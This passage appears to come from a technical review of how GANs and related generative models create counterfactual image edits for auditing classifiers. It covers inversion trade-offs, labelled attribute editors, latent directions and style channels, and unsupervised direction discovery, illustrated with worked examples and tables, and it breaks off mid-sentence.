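The GAN has the best FID in both directions and is by far the fastest. When adding tumours, ACE flips the classifier's prediction on slightly more scans than the GAN does, and changes the pixels only a seventh as much. This makes ACE more useful for learning how little it takes to change the prediction. But a real tumour is a large change, so a very small edit that flips the prediction may not look like one. He and Gori report that the diffusion methods often added tumours that were too small or in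 the wrong place, and had trouble removing large ones completely.

Speed alone is no longer a strong reason to choose a GAN. The 0.25-second figure excludes training time, and each dataset needs its own generator and two encoders. The comparison also omits the newest diffusion methods. One of these, FiRe, makes 1,000 edits in 6.37 minutes, or 0.38 seconds each, though on faces half as wide as the brain scans and on different hardware.

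### Edits chosen without the classifier

Since no classifier takes part in making these images, it is unclear whether they explain a classifier at all, even when they flip its answer. Suppose that every patient with a tumour went through the same scanner, and that this scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner. Let t be 1 if a scan shows a tumour and m be 1 if it shows the mark. Consider two classifiers with the logits

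ℓ₁ = −2 + 4t and ℓ₂ = −2 + 4m

The first classifier relies on the tumour and the second on the mark. A discriminator could use the mark to tell the two sets apart, so training moves the mark out of the common part and into s, along with the tumour. The swap then adds both the tumour and the mark, which raises each classifier's logit from −2 to 2 and its probability from 12 to 88 percent. The edited image and the flipped prediction are therefore the same for a good classifier and a useless one.

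The flip shows that something in the swapped bundle matters to the classifier. Finding out what requires changing the mark and the tumour separately and comparing the scores. He and Gori's images primarily explain the data, and become evidence about a classifier only when someone separates the bundled features. He and Gori also note that without strong assumptions the data do not determine a unique split, and that their method cannot discover causes.

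Leaving out the classifier helps an auditor in one way: an edit made without the classifier's gradient can't have exploited a quirk of that classifier, so a flipped prediction is less likely to be adversarial. He and Gori also increased the class-specific change gradually from nothing to full strength, and the classifier's probability changed smoothly as they did.

The evidence favours a GAN when the images are uniform and the auditor wants to change one attribute or style channel by a controlled amount across many images. Diffusion and flow models are better for varied scenes and for making a single realistic edit to each photograph.

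### Finding a code for a real image

StyleGAN turns codes into images but has no built-in way of going back. Inversion means finding a code w for which G(w) looks like the photograph x. A typical measure of the error, which He and Gori use in training, is

‖x − G(w)‖² + ‖V(x) − V(G(w))‖²

The first term compares the pixels of the two pictures. The second compares features V that a standard image-recognition network computes from them, and penalises differences a person would notice.

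One way to find w is to optimise it separately for each photograph by gradient descent, for up to a few thousand steps. Another is to train an encoder, a network that maps an image to a code in a single pass. Tov and colleagues compare the two. Optimisation usually reproduces the photograph more accurately, but it is much slower and its codes respond less well to editing. They suggest this is because an encoder's output varies fairly smoothly with the image, which keeps its codes in a compact region, while optimisation can end up almost anywhere in the space.

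The 2021 encoder pSp, which He and Gori use for their scans, produces codes in W+. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, such a code holds 7,168 numbers, 14 times as many as a code in W. The extra numbers allow a much closer match to the photograph, but they also allow combinations that the generator was not trained on, because every layer normally receives the same code during training.

### Faithful reconstruction against editability

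An example with two numbers shows the conflict. Suppose a generator has two layers, the first setting one property of the image to w₁ and the second setting another to w₂, and that w₁ always equalled w₂ in training. Now take a photograph whose properties are 1 and 0.4. The best code with equal numbers is (0.7, 0.7), with a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The code (1, 0.4) has no error, but it is far from any code used in training. The image may look right at that point but become distorted when someone moves the code in a direction that works for other codes.

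Tov and colleagues demonstrated this with a picture of a car. They generated it from an ordinary W code and applied several edits, which worked well. Then they inverted the same picture into W+ as if it were a photograph, with no restriction on the codes. The reconstruction looked almost identical to the original, but the same edits now distorted the car, so the distortion must have come from the codes.

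An inversion has three distinct qualities. Distortion is the difference between the reconstruction and the photograph. Perceptual quality is how realistic the reconstruction looks, regardless of whether it matches the photograph. Editability is whether latent directions change the reconstruction in meaningful and separate ways. As a code approaches W, distortion increases, but perceptual quality and editability improve.

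Their encoder, e4e, compromises between reconstructing the image accurately and keeping the layers' codes close together. It outputs one code w for the first layer and a set of offsets for the others, so the layers receive w, w + Δ₁, w + Δ₂ and so on. Training begins with a single shared code and lets the offsets grow gradually. A discriminator trained to recognise codes from W also pushes each layer's code towards that distribution. In the two-number case, adding a penalty of Δ² to the squared error gives w = 0.8 and Δ = −0.2, so the code is (0.8, 0.6). The error is 0.08, less than half that of the best shared code, and the two numbers differ by only 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the perfect reconstruction.

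Wu and colleagues had found the same conflict in 2020 when they optimised codes in three of StyleGAN2's spaces. Reconstruction was best in S, then W+, then W, but edits looked most natural in W, then W+, then S. Because single channels separate attributes best in S, they still edited there, but used an encoder to find the starting point. They trained the encoder on photographs reduced to 128 pixels on a side, so its reconstructions were good likenesses with some compression artefacts. Fifty steps of optimisation in S then removed the artefacts. Wu and colleagues think this works because the encoder has already placed the code close to the images the generator can produce, and fifty steps are too few to move it far away.

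Another approach leaves the code where it edits well and changes the generator. Pivotal tuning inversion (PTI) first finds a code in W that gives a rough likeness, then adjusts the generator's weights until the same code reproduces the photograph closely. The drawback for explaining a classifier is that every photograph then has its own slightly different generator, so an auditor who applies one latent direction to a thousand faces can no longer assume it has the same effect on all of them. Zeng and colleagues note in the CLEAR paper that ECED, an earlier diffusion method, similarly tunes its decoder for each input to keep the background intact, which makes it somewhat slower.

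StyleFeatureEditor, from 2024, stores the missing detail in the generator's intermediate feature maps. These are grids, so they can record where a fine line or a blood vessel lies, which a W code cannot easily do. Known latent directions apply to codes, not to feature maps, so He and Gori adapted the method. They run the generator on the original code and on the swapped code, and take the difference between the feature maps at the ninth layer. A trained network then combines this difference with the feature maps of the source image, and the generator's remaining layers produce the final image.

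The peak signal-to-noise ratio of reconstructed healthy brain scans rose from 24.0 to 38.2 decibels. This ratio is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the error fell by a factor of about 26. Scans with tumours improved almost as much. The share of swapped scans that received the intended label dropped slightly, from 93.9 to 91.4 percent, possibly because the stored feature maps preserve some signs of the old class along with the detail. There was no such drop for blood cells, so the effect seems to depend on the images.

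The diffusion autoencoder of Sobieski and Biecek similarly splits an image into a short code for editing and a large noise map for detail. This split makes its reconstructions accurate, but editing the short code cannot deliberately change anything that only the noise map holds, such as an earring.

### Checking the reconstruction before any edit

Before any edit, the target classifier must give the reconstruction the same score as the original image. Low pixel error and perceptual distance do not guarantee this. For example, a reconstruction may omit a lesion that decides the diagnosis but covers too few pixels to noticeably affect the peak signal-to-noise ratio.

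Suppose a classifier gives a face a logit of 1.0 for "old", a probability of 73 percent. The face's reconstruction has a logit of −0.3, or 43 percent, and the edited reconstruction has a logit of −1.0, or 27 percent. Inversion changed the label, and the edit then lowered the logit by 0.7. Someone who compares only the original and edited images would wrongly attribute the label change and the full drop of 2.0 to the edit.

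Cao and colleagues take the starting label in LeapFactual from the reconstruction, which keeps the search consistent because every later image comes from the same generator. But if inversion has changed the label, the search explains a decision the classifier did not make about the photograph.

The check takes one extra run of the classifier per image. It should compare logits as well as labels, because a large shift can leave the label unchanged. If the shift is about as large as the effect of the edit, an auditor can invert the image again with a more faithful method or leave it out. An auditor who leaves images out should report how many, because generators tend to fail on unusual faces, and the classifier may fail on those faces too. Training the generator with the classifier in the loop can make the shift smaller. Subtracting the reconstruction's score from the edited image's score corrects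 for the shift, but if the reconstruction has lost a pair of glasses, subtraction cannot show how removing them would have changed the score.

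## Editing a known attribute

To find out whether an age classifier relies on glasses, we have to put glasses on a face without also making it look older. Three common ways to do this need very different amounts of labelled data. We can train a generator on a large set of photographs labelled for glasses and other attributes. We can take a pretrained GAN and find a latent direction that adds glasses, which requires a classifier that recognises them. Or we can look for a single style channel that controls glasses, which requires a few dozen example pictures at most.

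### Generators trained with labels

Training an image editor would be easy with pairs of photographs that differ in only one attribute, but such pairs hardly exist. AttGAN and StarGAN, both released in November 2017, instead learn from unpaired, labeled photographs.

AttGAN's encoder turns a photograph x into a code, and its decoder redraws the face from that code and a list of attribute values. Let a be the photograph's own labels, b the labels we want, and G(x; b) the edited face. Training lowers the sum

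100 · ‖x − G(x; a)‖₁ + 10 · L_attr(G(x; b), b) + L_adv(G(x; b))

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the network to return the photograph unchanged when the list contains the photograph's own labels. This teaches it to keep the person's identity, the lighting and the background. The attribute loss is the cross-entropy of an attribute classifier, summed over the whole list. It makes the new glasses appear and penalises an edit that also removes a beard. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator and keeps the face realistic.

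*AttGAN* tests the effect of removing each of these terms. Without the attribute loss, the network returned the original face. Without the reconstruction loss, the attributes were right but the faces looked like different people. Without the adversarial loss, the faces again barely changed, apart from some noise, even though the attribute loss was still in place. The paper suggests that the network had learned to produce adversarial examples that fooled the attribute classifier. If so, the adversarial loss forces the edit to be visible.

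The reconstruction loss never compares an edited face with the original, so whether an edit preserves unlabelled details, such as wrinkles, depends on how well the network applies to editing what it learned from redrawing unedited faces. *AttGAN* argues that this learning carries over because the two tasks are similar and the network learns them together.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, brought the edited face into the loss. Their generator edits the photograph to the new labels c, then edits the result back to the original labels c′, and training lowers

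L_adv + L_cls + 10 · ‖x − G(G(x; c); c′)‖₁

Here L_cls serves the same purpose as AttGAN's attribute loss. The last term, the cycle loss, keeps the information needed to recover the original. But it requires only that the edit be reversible, so it does not penalize a network that deepens the wrinkles whenever it adds glasses and smooths them whenever it removes glasses.

In *AttGAN*'s comparison, AttGAN and StarGAN changed the intended attribute about equally often. StarGAN disturbed the other labelled attributes slightly less, but AttGAN's faces looked more natural. StarGAN's smaller side effects probably matter more for explaining a classifier.

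StarGAN uses one generator for all its attributes. Earlier methods needed a separate generator for each ordered pair of image groups, so four groups required twelve. StarGAN's generator takes a complete list of labels, and a zero means that the attribute should be absent from the output. Choi and colleagues showed this by training StarGAN on two datasets, one labelled for facial attributes and one for expressions, and then deliberately setting it to read the wrong set of labels. It read the facial-attribute labels, which were all zero, and because zero for "young" meant "old", it aged the faces instead of changing their expressions. An auditor who wants to change only the glasses must therefore fill in the photograph's true values for every other attribute.

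A yes-or-no label for glasses also doesn't specify what kind to draw. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) points out that StarGAN learns a single fixed output per group, and that StarGAN v2 replaced the labels with style codes that allow many outputs. An extension of AttGAN adds a control for the style of each attribute. Controlling style is useful in an audit because a classifier may respond to thin reading glasses but not to sunglasses.

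### Edits that can only change shape

A network of this type can also restrict the kind of change it makes. *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* (Arudkar, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adapts StarGAN to three-dimensional brain scans and requires every edit to be a change of shape. The network is given the class that the target classifier should output, such as "Parkinson's disease", as its label, so nobody has to name an attribute.

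Their generator outputs a displacement field rather than a new scan. The field specifies how far and in which direction to shift the tissue at each point, and a fixed procedure warps the original scan accordingly. The field is smooth and invertible, so tissue can stretch or shrink but cannot tear or fold over itself. Arudkar and colleagues checked this by computing the ratio of each small volume's new size to its old size, which was above zero everywhere. In place of StarGAN's cycle loss, they penalise large or abrupt displacements and differences between blurred versions of the original and warped scans.

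The first test of the method used a made-up disease. Each diseased scan had either shrunken white matter in the cerebellum or a deformed right ventricle, and the classifier recognised these scans with 99.8 percent accuracy. The edits flipped at least 99.6 percent of its predictions, and the average displacement was largest where the simulated changes had been made. Edits from diseased to healthy showed both features, but edits from healthy to diseased showed only one, because one feature is enough to make a scan look diseased. Checking only the healthy-to-diseased edits would therefore have missed the other feature.

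For Parkinson's disease, the classifier was 77.9 percent accurate, and the edits flipped all of its predictions. Arudkar and colleagues then applied the deformation to one of five brain regions at a time. Applying it only to the region that includes the midbrain flipped the predictions for 93.2 percent of the healthy scans and 99.2 percent of the patients' scans. But leaving that region out undid at most 4.2 percent of the flips, so changes elsewhere were usually enough too.

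The direction of the change is less clear than its location. According to the results section, the brainstem expands when a healthy scan is edited towards Parkinson's, but according to the discussion, the classifier learned brainstem atrophy (shrinkage).

Restricting edits to shape makes them easier to interpret, but it can hide other things the classifier uses. All the patients' scans came from one research project, and most of the healthy scans came from two others, so the classifier could have learned differences in brightness or texture between the projects. A network that only moves tissue could not reveal this. Arudkar and colleagues also trained a version that could change brightness. It flipped at least 98.5 percent of the predictions, and its average change in brightness was about a fifteenth of that made by the shape-only version. The classifier therefore responds to more than large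 changes of shape, and the successful shape edits do not prove that shape determined its original predictions.

### Directions in a fixed GAN

Training an editor takes labels for the whole training set, and adding an attribute to the list means training again. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, avoided this by leaving the generator alone and adding the labels afterwards. Their procedure for one attribute is as follows:

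1. Draw 500,000 random latent codes and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for the attribute with a scoring classifier, in their case one trained on CelebA's labels.
3. Keep the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to 70 percent of these codes. It finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.
5. Take the vector n that has length 1 and points straight across the boundary, towards the high scores.

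Using only faces with extreme scores avoids those on which the scoring classifier is least reliable, such as middle-aged faces when the attribute is age. Many faces have to be generated, partly because few of them wear glasses.

The edit is then

z′ = z + αn

where α sets its strength. The reasoning behind it is that n·z, the signed distance from the boundary, should be proportional to the attribute's score: f = λ(n·z). Since n·n = 1, the edit raises the score by λα.

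This works only if a flat boundary separates the codes well. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, reports how often the boundary agreed with the scoring classifier. The generator was PGGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN that has no W space.

| Codes tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
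| 6,000 extreme codes not used for fitting | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| The other 480,000 codes | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

Accuracy is lower in the second row partly because it includes all the ambiguous faces, which the scoring classifier labels less reliably. Even a direction that predicts the attribute with perfect accuracy could change other features of the face when we move along it.

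Large steps along an attribute's direction can change more than that attribute. For a random code, n·z follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. An edit that goes further makes the generator produce images unlike those it learned to produce. When Shen and colleagues moved PGGAN faces that far along the gender direction, the faces no longer looked like the same person. A change in the target classifier's output at such a distance is therefore weak evidence about the attribute's effect.

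### Correlations in the latent space

Smaller steps can also have side effects, because a GAN reproduces the correlations in its training photographs. In CelebA-HQ, the celebrity portraits used to train PGGAN, older people and men wear glasses more often. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in the attribute directions. The cosine n₁·n₂, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, was 0.38 for age and glasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. The pose and smile directions were nearly at right angles to all the others.

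If scores are linear in the code, this cosine should equal the correlation between two attributes' scores across random faces. The measured correlations were close to the cosines, at 0.35, 0.42 and 0.47. The cosine also predicts how much editing one attribute changes another's score. A step α along n₁ changes the second score by λ₂α(n₁·n₂), which is the cosine times the change from an equal step along n₂.

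Shen and colleagues' re-scoring test provides a check on the linear model. They edited 2,000 generated faces and ran the scoring classifier again. In PGGAN, age edits raised the age score by 0.50 on average, and glasses edits raised the glasses score by 0.24. The cosine between the age and glasses directions is 0.38, so under the linear model an age edit should raise the glasses score by 0.38 × 0.24 = 0.09, and a glasses edit should raise the age score by 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19. The measured values were 0.08 and 0.19. Shen and colleagues note that the side effects are asymmetric, and the linear model accounts for most of that asymmetry.

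In the same test, the plain glasses direction moved the gender score towards "male" by 0.37, more than it moved the glasses score. This is a problem for using the direction in an audit.

### Removing a correlated attribute from a direction

Shen and colleagues reduce such side effects by projection. We want a direction d that changes attribute 1 and leaves attribute 2 alone, which means that d·n₂ = 0. Subtracting some multiple c of n₂ from n₁ gives d = n₁ − c·n₂. Then d·n₂ = n₁·n₂ − c, because n₂ has length 1, and this is zero if c = n₁·n₂. So

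d = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

If the direction for glasses is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for age is n₂ = (0, 1), a step of 2 along n₁ changes the code by (1.6, 1.2) and so moves age by 1.2. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, so removing the age component from n₁ gives d = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 · (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). A step of 2 along d changes the code by (1.6, 0), which leaves age unchanged.

Suppose a classifier ignores glasses and gives "old" the logit −2 + 1.5a, where a is the movement in age. The unprojected edit would raise the probability of "old" from 12 to 45 percent, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on glasses. The projected edit would leave the probability at 12 percent.

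Projection makes the edit weaker. In the example, a step of 2 changes the glasses attribute by 2 before projection but only by 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 after it, so the same change requires a longer step, which increases the risk of drift. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the part of n₁ in the space spanned by their directions. Shen and colleagues used this to add glasses to PGGAN faces while keeping age and gender the same.

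The method can hold fixed only what the scoring classifier measures, and that classifier may be biased. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on men, so its highest-scoring faces would be mostly women and the resulting direction would partly represent "female". The problem is worse if the scoring classifier shares the bias under investigation. Suppose its age score is a + 0.5b, where a is how old the face looks and b is how prominent the glasses are. Holding that score fixed while raising b by 1 lowers a by 0.5, so the edit adds glasses and makes the face younger. A target classifier with the logit −2 + 1.5a + 0.5b would then fall by 0.25, although glasses alone raise it by 0.5. The projection would reverse the apparent sign of the bias. Someone therefore has to look at the edited faces as well as their scores.

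### Why projection did little in W

As expected, StyleGAN's W space is in most respects better than Z for finding editing directions. Boundaries in W separated codes more accurately, and long edits changed less of the rest of the face. The edited faces were also closer to the originals, as measured by a face recognition network.

Almost all the directions in W were at right angles to one another, so projection subtracted almost nothing. Age edits in W still raised the glasses score by 0.20 in the re-scoring test, compared with 0.32 in Z, although under the linear model they should not have affected it. Shen and colleagues explain that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses but is at right angles to the separate glasses direction.

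Editing age can add glasses even when the two directions are nearly orthogonal, if the generator has more than one way to produce glasses. Suppose that w₁ controls age, and that the generator produces glasses whenever w₂ is above 1 or w₁ is above 2. Few random codes have w₁ above 2, so a boundary fitted to faces with and without glasses depends almost entirely on w₂. The age direction is then (1, 0) and the glasses direction is roughly (0, 1), so their cosine is near zero. But a large step in age still pushes w₁ above 2 and adds glasses. Projection doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the overlap between two straight directions, and here the link between the attributes comes from the generator's nonlinear response.

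Shen and colleagues separated age from glasses more cleanly by projecting in Z instead of W. In their layer tests in W, the glasses direction had nearly all its effect in the first four of the 18 layers, while the age direction also had a substantial effect in the next four. Another option is therefore to apply the age direction only to those next four layers, which should age a face with less risk of adding glasses.

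### Single style channels

The third option is to edit a single style channel in StyleSpace (S). Wu and colleagues tested how well the individual numbers in each latent space separate attributes. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with 40 attribute classifiers, and trained models to predict the attributes from the codes. Disentanglement is high if each number helps to predict at most one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number, and both have a maximum of 1.

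| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In a separate test, W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and S scored 0.63, but these scores are not comparable with those in the table because the test used different images.

These scores apply to single numbers, not to directions that combine many of them. Z's normal distribution is the same in every direction, so training doesn't favor aligning an attribute with any one of Z's 512 numbers, even if Z has a good direction for that attribute. Z's low score is therefore not evidence against InterFaceGAN. Because S scores high, we can often edit one number instead of searching for a direction.

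To find the right number, Wu and colleagues collect images that show the attribute and look for channels whose values are unusual in all of them. For each example, they take a channel's style value s and compute

δ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all generated images. The relevance of the channel is

θ = |mean of δ| / (standard deviation of δ)

taken over the examples. Suppose that three people with grey hair have δ values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in one channel, and −1, 2 and 5 in another. Both channels average 2, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a relevance of 4, while the second has a standard deviation of 3 and a relevance of 0.67. The first channel is the better candidate, because it is high for everyone with grey hair.

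The method needs no negative examples, which for an attribute such as blond hair would have to cover every other hair colour. Wu and colleagues first used 1,000 examples per attribute and checked the 30 most relevant channels by eye. They then repeated the search for sideburns, smiles and grey hair with sets of 10, 20 and 30 examples. With 20 examples, one of the confirmed channels was among the top five that act on the relevant part of the face more than 92 percent of the time.

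The larger search covered 26 of CelebA's 40 attributes. Wu and colleagues had dropped the others because they were too rare in the generated faces, too subjective, or too close to the average face. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of the 26, including glasses, smiling, grey hair and lipstick. For 14 of those 16, the channel ranked most relevant did control the attribute. Glasses had four controlling channels, so an auditor can try each one. If all four shift the age classifier's output in the same direction, the shift is unlikely to be a side effect of one particular channel.

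The ten attributes without a channel were youth, chubbiness, high cheekbones, a big nose, big lips, bags under the eyes, brown hair, straight hair, and arched and bushy eyebrows. Most seem to go together with other visible properties in the training photographs. High cheekbones go with smiling, big lips with skin colour, and bags under the eyes with eye size. Youth combines several properties, and the search found separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. These may be more useful than a single age channel for testing an age classifier, because the tester can change one sign of age at a time.

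Wu and colleagues count arched and bushy eyebrows as failures of the example-based search. They found channels for both with another method, which looks for channels that affect only one region of the face. The generator may therefore have a channel for an attribute even when the example-based search does not find one.

Using a measure they call attribute dependency, Wu and colleagues found that single channels also had smaller side effects than InterFaceGAN's directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. For example, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, while the single channel appeared to change only the hair. But all three of these attributes have a good channel. For the other ten, which lack one, a direction or a trained editor may be the only choice.

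### Later supervised editors

Since 2020, most new editors have tried to replace the straight direction with something more flexible while keeping the generator fixed. The survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes StyleFlow, which trains an invertible network on W. Like LeapFactual, StyleFlow runs its network backwards conditioned on the current attributes, then forwards conditioned on the desired ones, so the path through W can bend and differ from face to face.

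*StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (Bedychaj, Tabor and Śmieja, 2024) gets a similar result with a simpler network. An encoder turns a W code into a list (c₁, …, c_K, s₁, …, s_M), where each c represents one labelled attribute and the s values represent everything else. To edit an attribute, one changes its c, and a decoder turns the list back into a W code. Training penalises differences between the original image and the one generated from the decoded W code, and between each c and its label. If a face has the attribute, any c of 1 or more incurs no penalty, so different values can represent different kinds of beard, for example.

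They trained the network on 10,000 generated faces with labels from a commercial face-analysis service. They then compared it with StyleFlow and PluGeN, another method based on an invertible network. In the comparison, they raised the strength of each edit until a separate classifier recognised the new attribute.

| Edit | StyleAutoEncoder | PluGeN | StyleFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses | 90% | 94% | 88% |
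| Remove glasses | 74% | 78% | 67% |
| Add a beard | 78% | 55% | 67% |
| Add a smile | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Time for 500 images | about 20 seconds | about 5 minutes | about 1 hour |

None of the three methods was consistently best at preserving the rest of the image. StyleAutoEncoder had the smallest pixel error when adding glasses, and StyleFlow had the smallest when removing them. Each failed to remove glasses from at least a fifth of the faces, and an audit should report such failures.

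Newer methods also need fewer labels. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (2025) estimates a direction from ten or fewer labelled images. It takes the differences between the latent codes of faces with and without the attribute, then extracts the main direction these differences share. Other methods use a text description instead of labelled images.

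Some of the newest work again trains an editor with labels. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) lists two problems with latent directions in GANs: accurate inversion conflicts with editability, and directions for different attributes are not fully independent. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) describes the second problem in diffusion methods as well, and replaces the directions with a trained network that takes the photograph as input and outputs a new code with the attribute changed. Such a network can adapt the edit to each face, which should reduce side effects but makes audit results harder to interpret. A fixed direction or style channel applies the same change to every code, so differences in the classifier's response come from the faces and the classifier. With an adaptive editor, they may also arise because the editor changed some faces more than others.

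## Finding unknown attributes without looking at the classifier

We can look for attributes that nobody has thought to list by searching the generator for directions that change its images in a consistent way, without using labels or the target classifier. Each method relies on an assumption about what makes a direction meaningful, and that assumption largely determines which attributes the method finds.

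### Principal components of the codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, guess that the important directions are those along which the latent codes vary most. For StyleGAN2, they draw a million random codes z, convert each to its code w, and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the results. If μ is the average code, the covariance matrix C is the average of (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ, and the variance of the codes along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, which is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component, up to the 512th, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The calculation takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer.

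PCA would find nothing useful in Z, because the codes there are spread equally in all directions. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, has no W space, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on the output of an early layer and use regression to find the corresponding directions in Z.

On faces, the first component changes mainly gender, while the second changes both gender and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotates the head and changes almost nothing else. Restricting other components to chosen layers isolates lighting, hair colour and the height of the hair above the forehead. A person chooses the layers with sliders, looks at the results and names the edit.

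In every model Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of layout and viewpoint occur only in the first 20 components, and later ones change appearance and detail. The first 100 components of the face model hold 85 percent of the variance and determine nearly everything a viewer would notice. They also considered whether the codes form separate clusters, for example for faces with and without glasses, but found a single peak along each component. A search of W would therefore find no obvious gap between faces with glasses and faces without them.

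Some edits reproduce correlations in the training photographs. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. Other edits work only on some images. The wrinkle edit ages adults but barely changes a child's face, and the make-up edits have little effect on men. If a classifier's output stays the same when an edit has little effect, an auditor learns little about whether the classifier uses that attribute, because the attribute barely changed.

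### Eigenvectors of the weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, need no sampled codes at all. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the layer that first receives the code. This layer computes

y = Az + b

where A is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned constants. If we move the code by α along a direction n, the output becomes

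A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The change αAn is the same for every image. Shen and Zhou guess that the meaningful directions are those that make this change large, so they look for the n of length 1 that maximises

‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn

To keep the length at 1, they subtract λ(nᵀn − 1) and set the derivative with respect to n to zero. This gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, or

AᵀAn = λn

so n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. For such an n, ‖An‖² = nᵀ(λn) = λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore moves the layer's output most, and the others follow in order of their eigenvalues. In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into style values, and stacking the matrices of several layers gives directions for all of them together. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out how close the two methods are: *OptGAN* (2022) describes GANSpace as PCA on the codes and SeFa as approximately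 PCA on the weights.

A small example shows how SeFa can mix two attributes. Suppose the first number of a code ages the face and the second adds glasses, and the layer has the weights

A = [2 1; 1 2], so AᵀA = [5 4; 4 5]

with semicolons separating the rows. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 9, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 1. A unit step along the first moves the layer's output by 3, more than any other unit step, and it adds age and glasses together. The second adds age while removing glasses. Neither changes one attribute alone, because the effects of age and glasses on the layer overlap.

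In PGGAN, the direction that Shen and Zhou list for glasses also changed other attributes more than glasses. It raised the glasses score by only 0.09, against 0.24 for InterFaceGAN's direction, but raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. They conclude that SeFa did not find a separate direction for glasses because glasses do not cause a large enough variation. SeFa did better in StyleGAN, where it removed glasses from inverted photographs.

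A large change may also mean nothing to a viewer. Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions at several depths of the generator. For the later layers of a street-scene model, the paper's caption lists 36 directions as meaningful and 15 as having an obvious effect. The reverse seems more likely, since a viewer can hardly find meaning in a change that isn't visible.

### Directions that another network can tell apart

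Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, guess that a direction is meaningful if its effect is easy to distinguish from the effects of other directions. They leave the generator G unchanged and train two things together. One is a matrix A whose K columns are the directions. The other is a network R, called the reconstructor, that receives a pair of images

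G(z) and G(z + εaₖ)

where aₖ is column k of A and ε is the step length, drawn at random between −6 and 6. R must work out which direction produced the second image and how far the code moved. Training lowers

L = L_cl(k, k̂) + 0.25 · |ε − ε̂|

where k̂ and ε̂ are R's estimates and L_cl is the cross-entropy. The first term pushes the directions apart, because R can identify them more easily when each has its own visible effect. The second term makes the effect grow steadily with the step. Without it, training can find a direction that turns every face into the same face, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing.

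Training could also reach a trivial solution by making the columns of A very long, since a huge step gives nearly the same image from any starting code. Voynov and Babenko therefore fix each column's length at 1. In some experiments, they also require the columns to be at right angles to one another.

Voynov and Babenko evaluated the directions by measuring how accurately R identified them. They also had eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision look at each direction's effect on ten random images. An assessor accepted a direction only if it worked consistently and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. For comparison, they trained one reconstructor on random directions and another on the coordinate axes of the latent space.

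| Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random | 46% | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Accuracy, coordinate axes | 48% | 89% | 82% | 66% |
| Accuracy, learned | 88% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Accepted, random | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Accepted, coordinate axes | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Accepted, learned | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

Learning the directions helped a lot on digits and anime faces. But on celebrity faces, the assessors accepted learned directions hardly more often than random ones, and on ImageNet hardly more often than coordinate axes. Part of the gain on ImageNet was in variety, as 45 percent of the interpretable learned directions changed geometry, such as zoom or rotation, compared with 17 percent of the interpretable coordinate axes.

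R's accuracy is a poor substitute for the assessors' judgments. On anime faces, R identified random directions 85 percent of the time, although the assessors accepted none of them. On digits, removing the step-length term left R's accuracy at 88 percent but cut the acceptance rate from 47 to 27 percent.

The number of directions also matters. With only 15 directions in BigGAN, R's task was easy and the assessors accepted 30 percent of the directions, compared with 69 percent when there were 120. But using too many directions often produces duplicates.

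Voynov and Babenko found a BigGAN direction that turns the background white and leaves the object in place. They used it to make training data for a network that separates objects from backgrounds. On a standard set of photographs, the network's average error per pixel was 0.099, competitive with methods that use the same amount of labelling. An auditor could use such a direction to test whether an animal classifier relies on grass or snow behind the animal.

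Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, make a similar guess but compare changes inside the generator, so they need no reconstructor. They apply K directions to each of N codes and record how each edit changes the output of a chosen layer. The same direction should cause similar changes for different codes, and different directions should cause different ones. For each edit, the loss is

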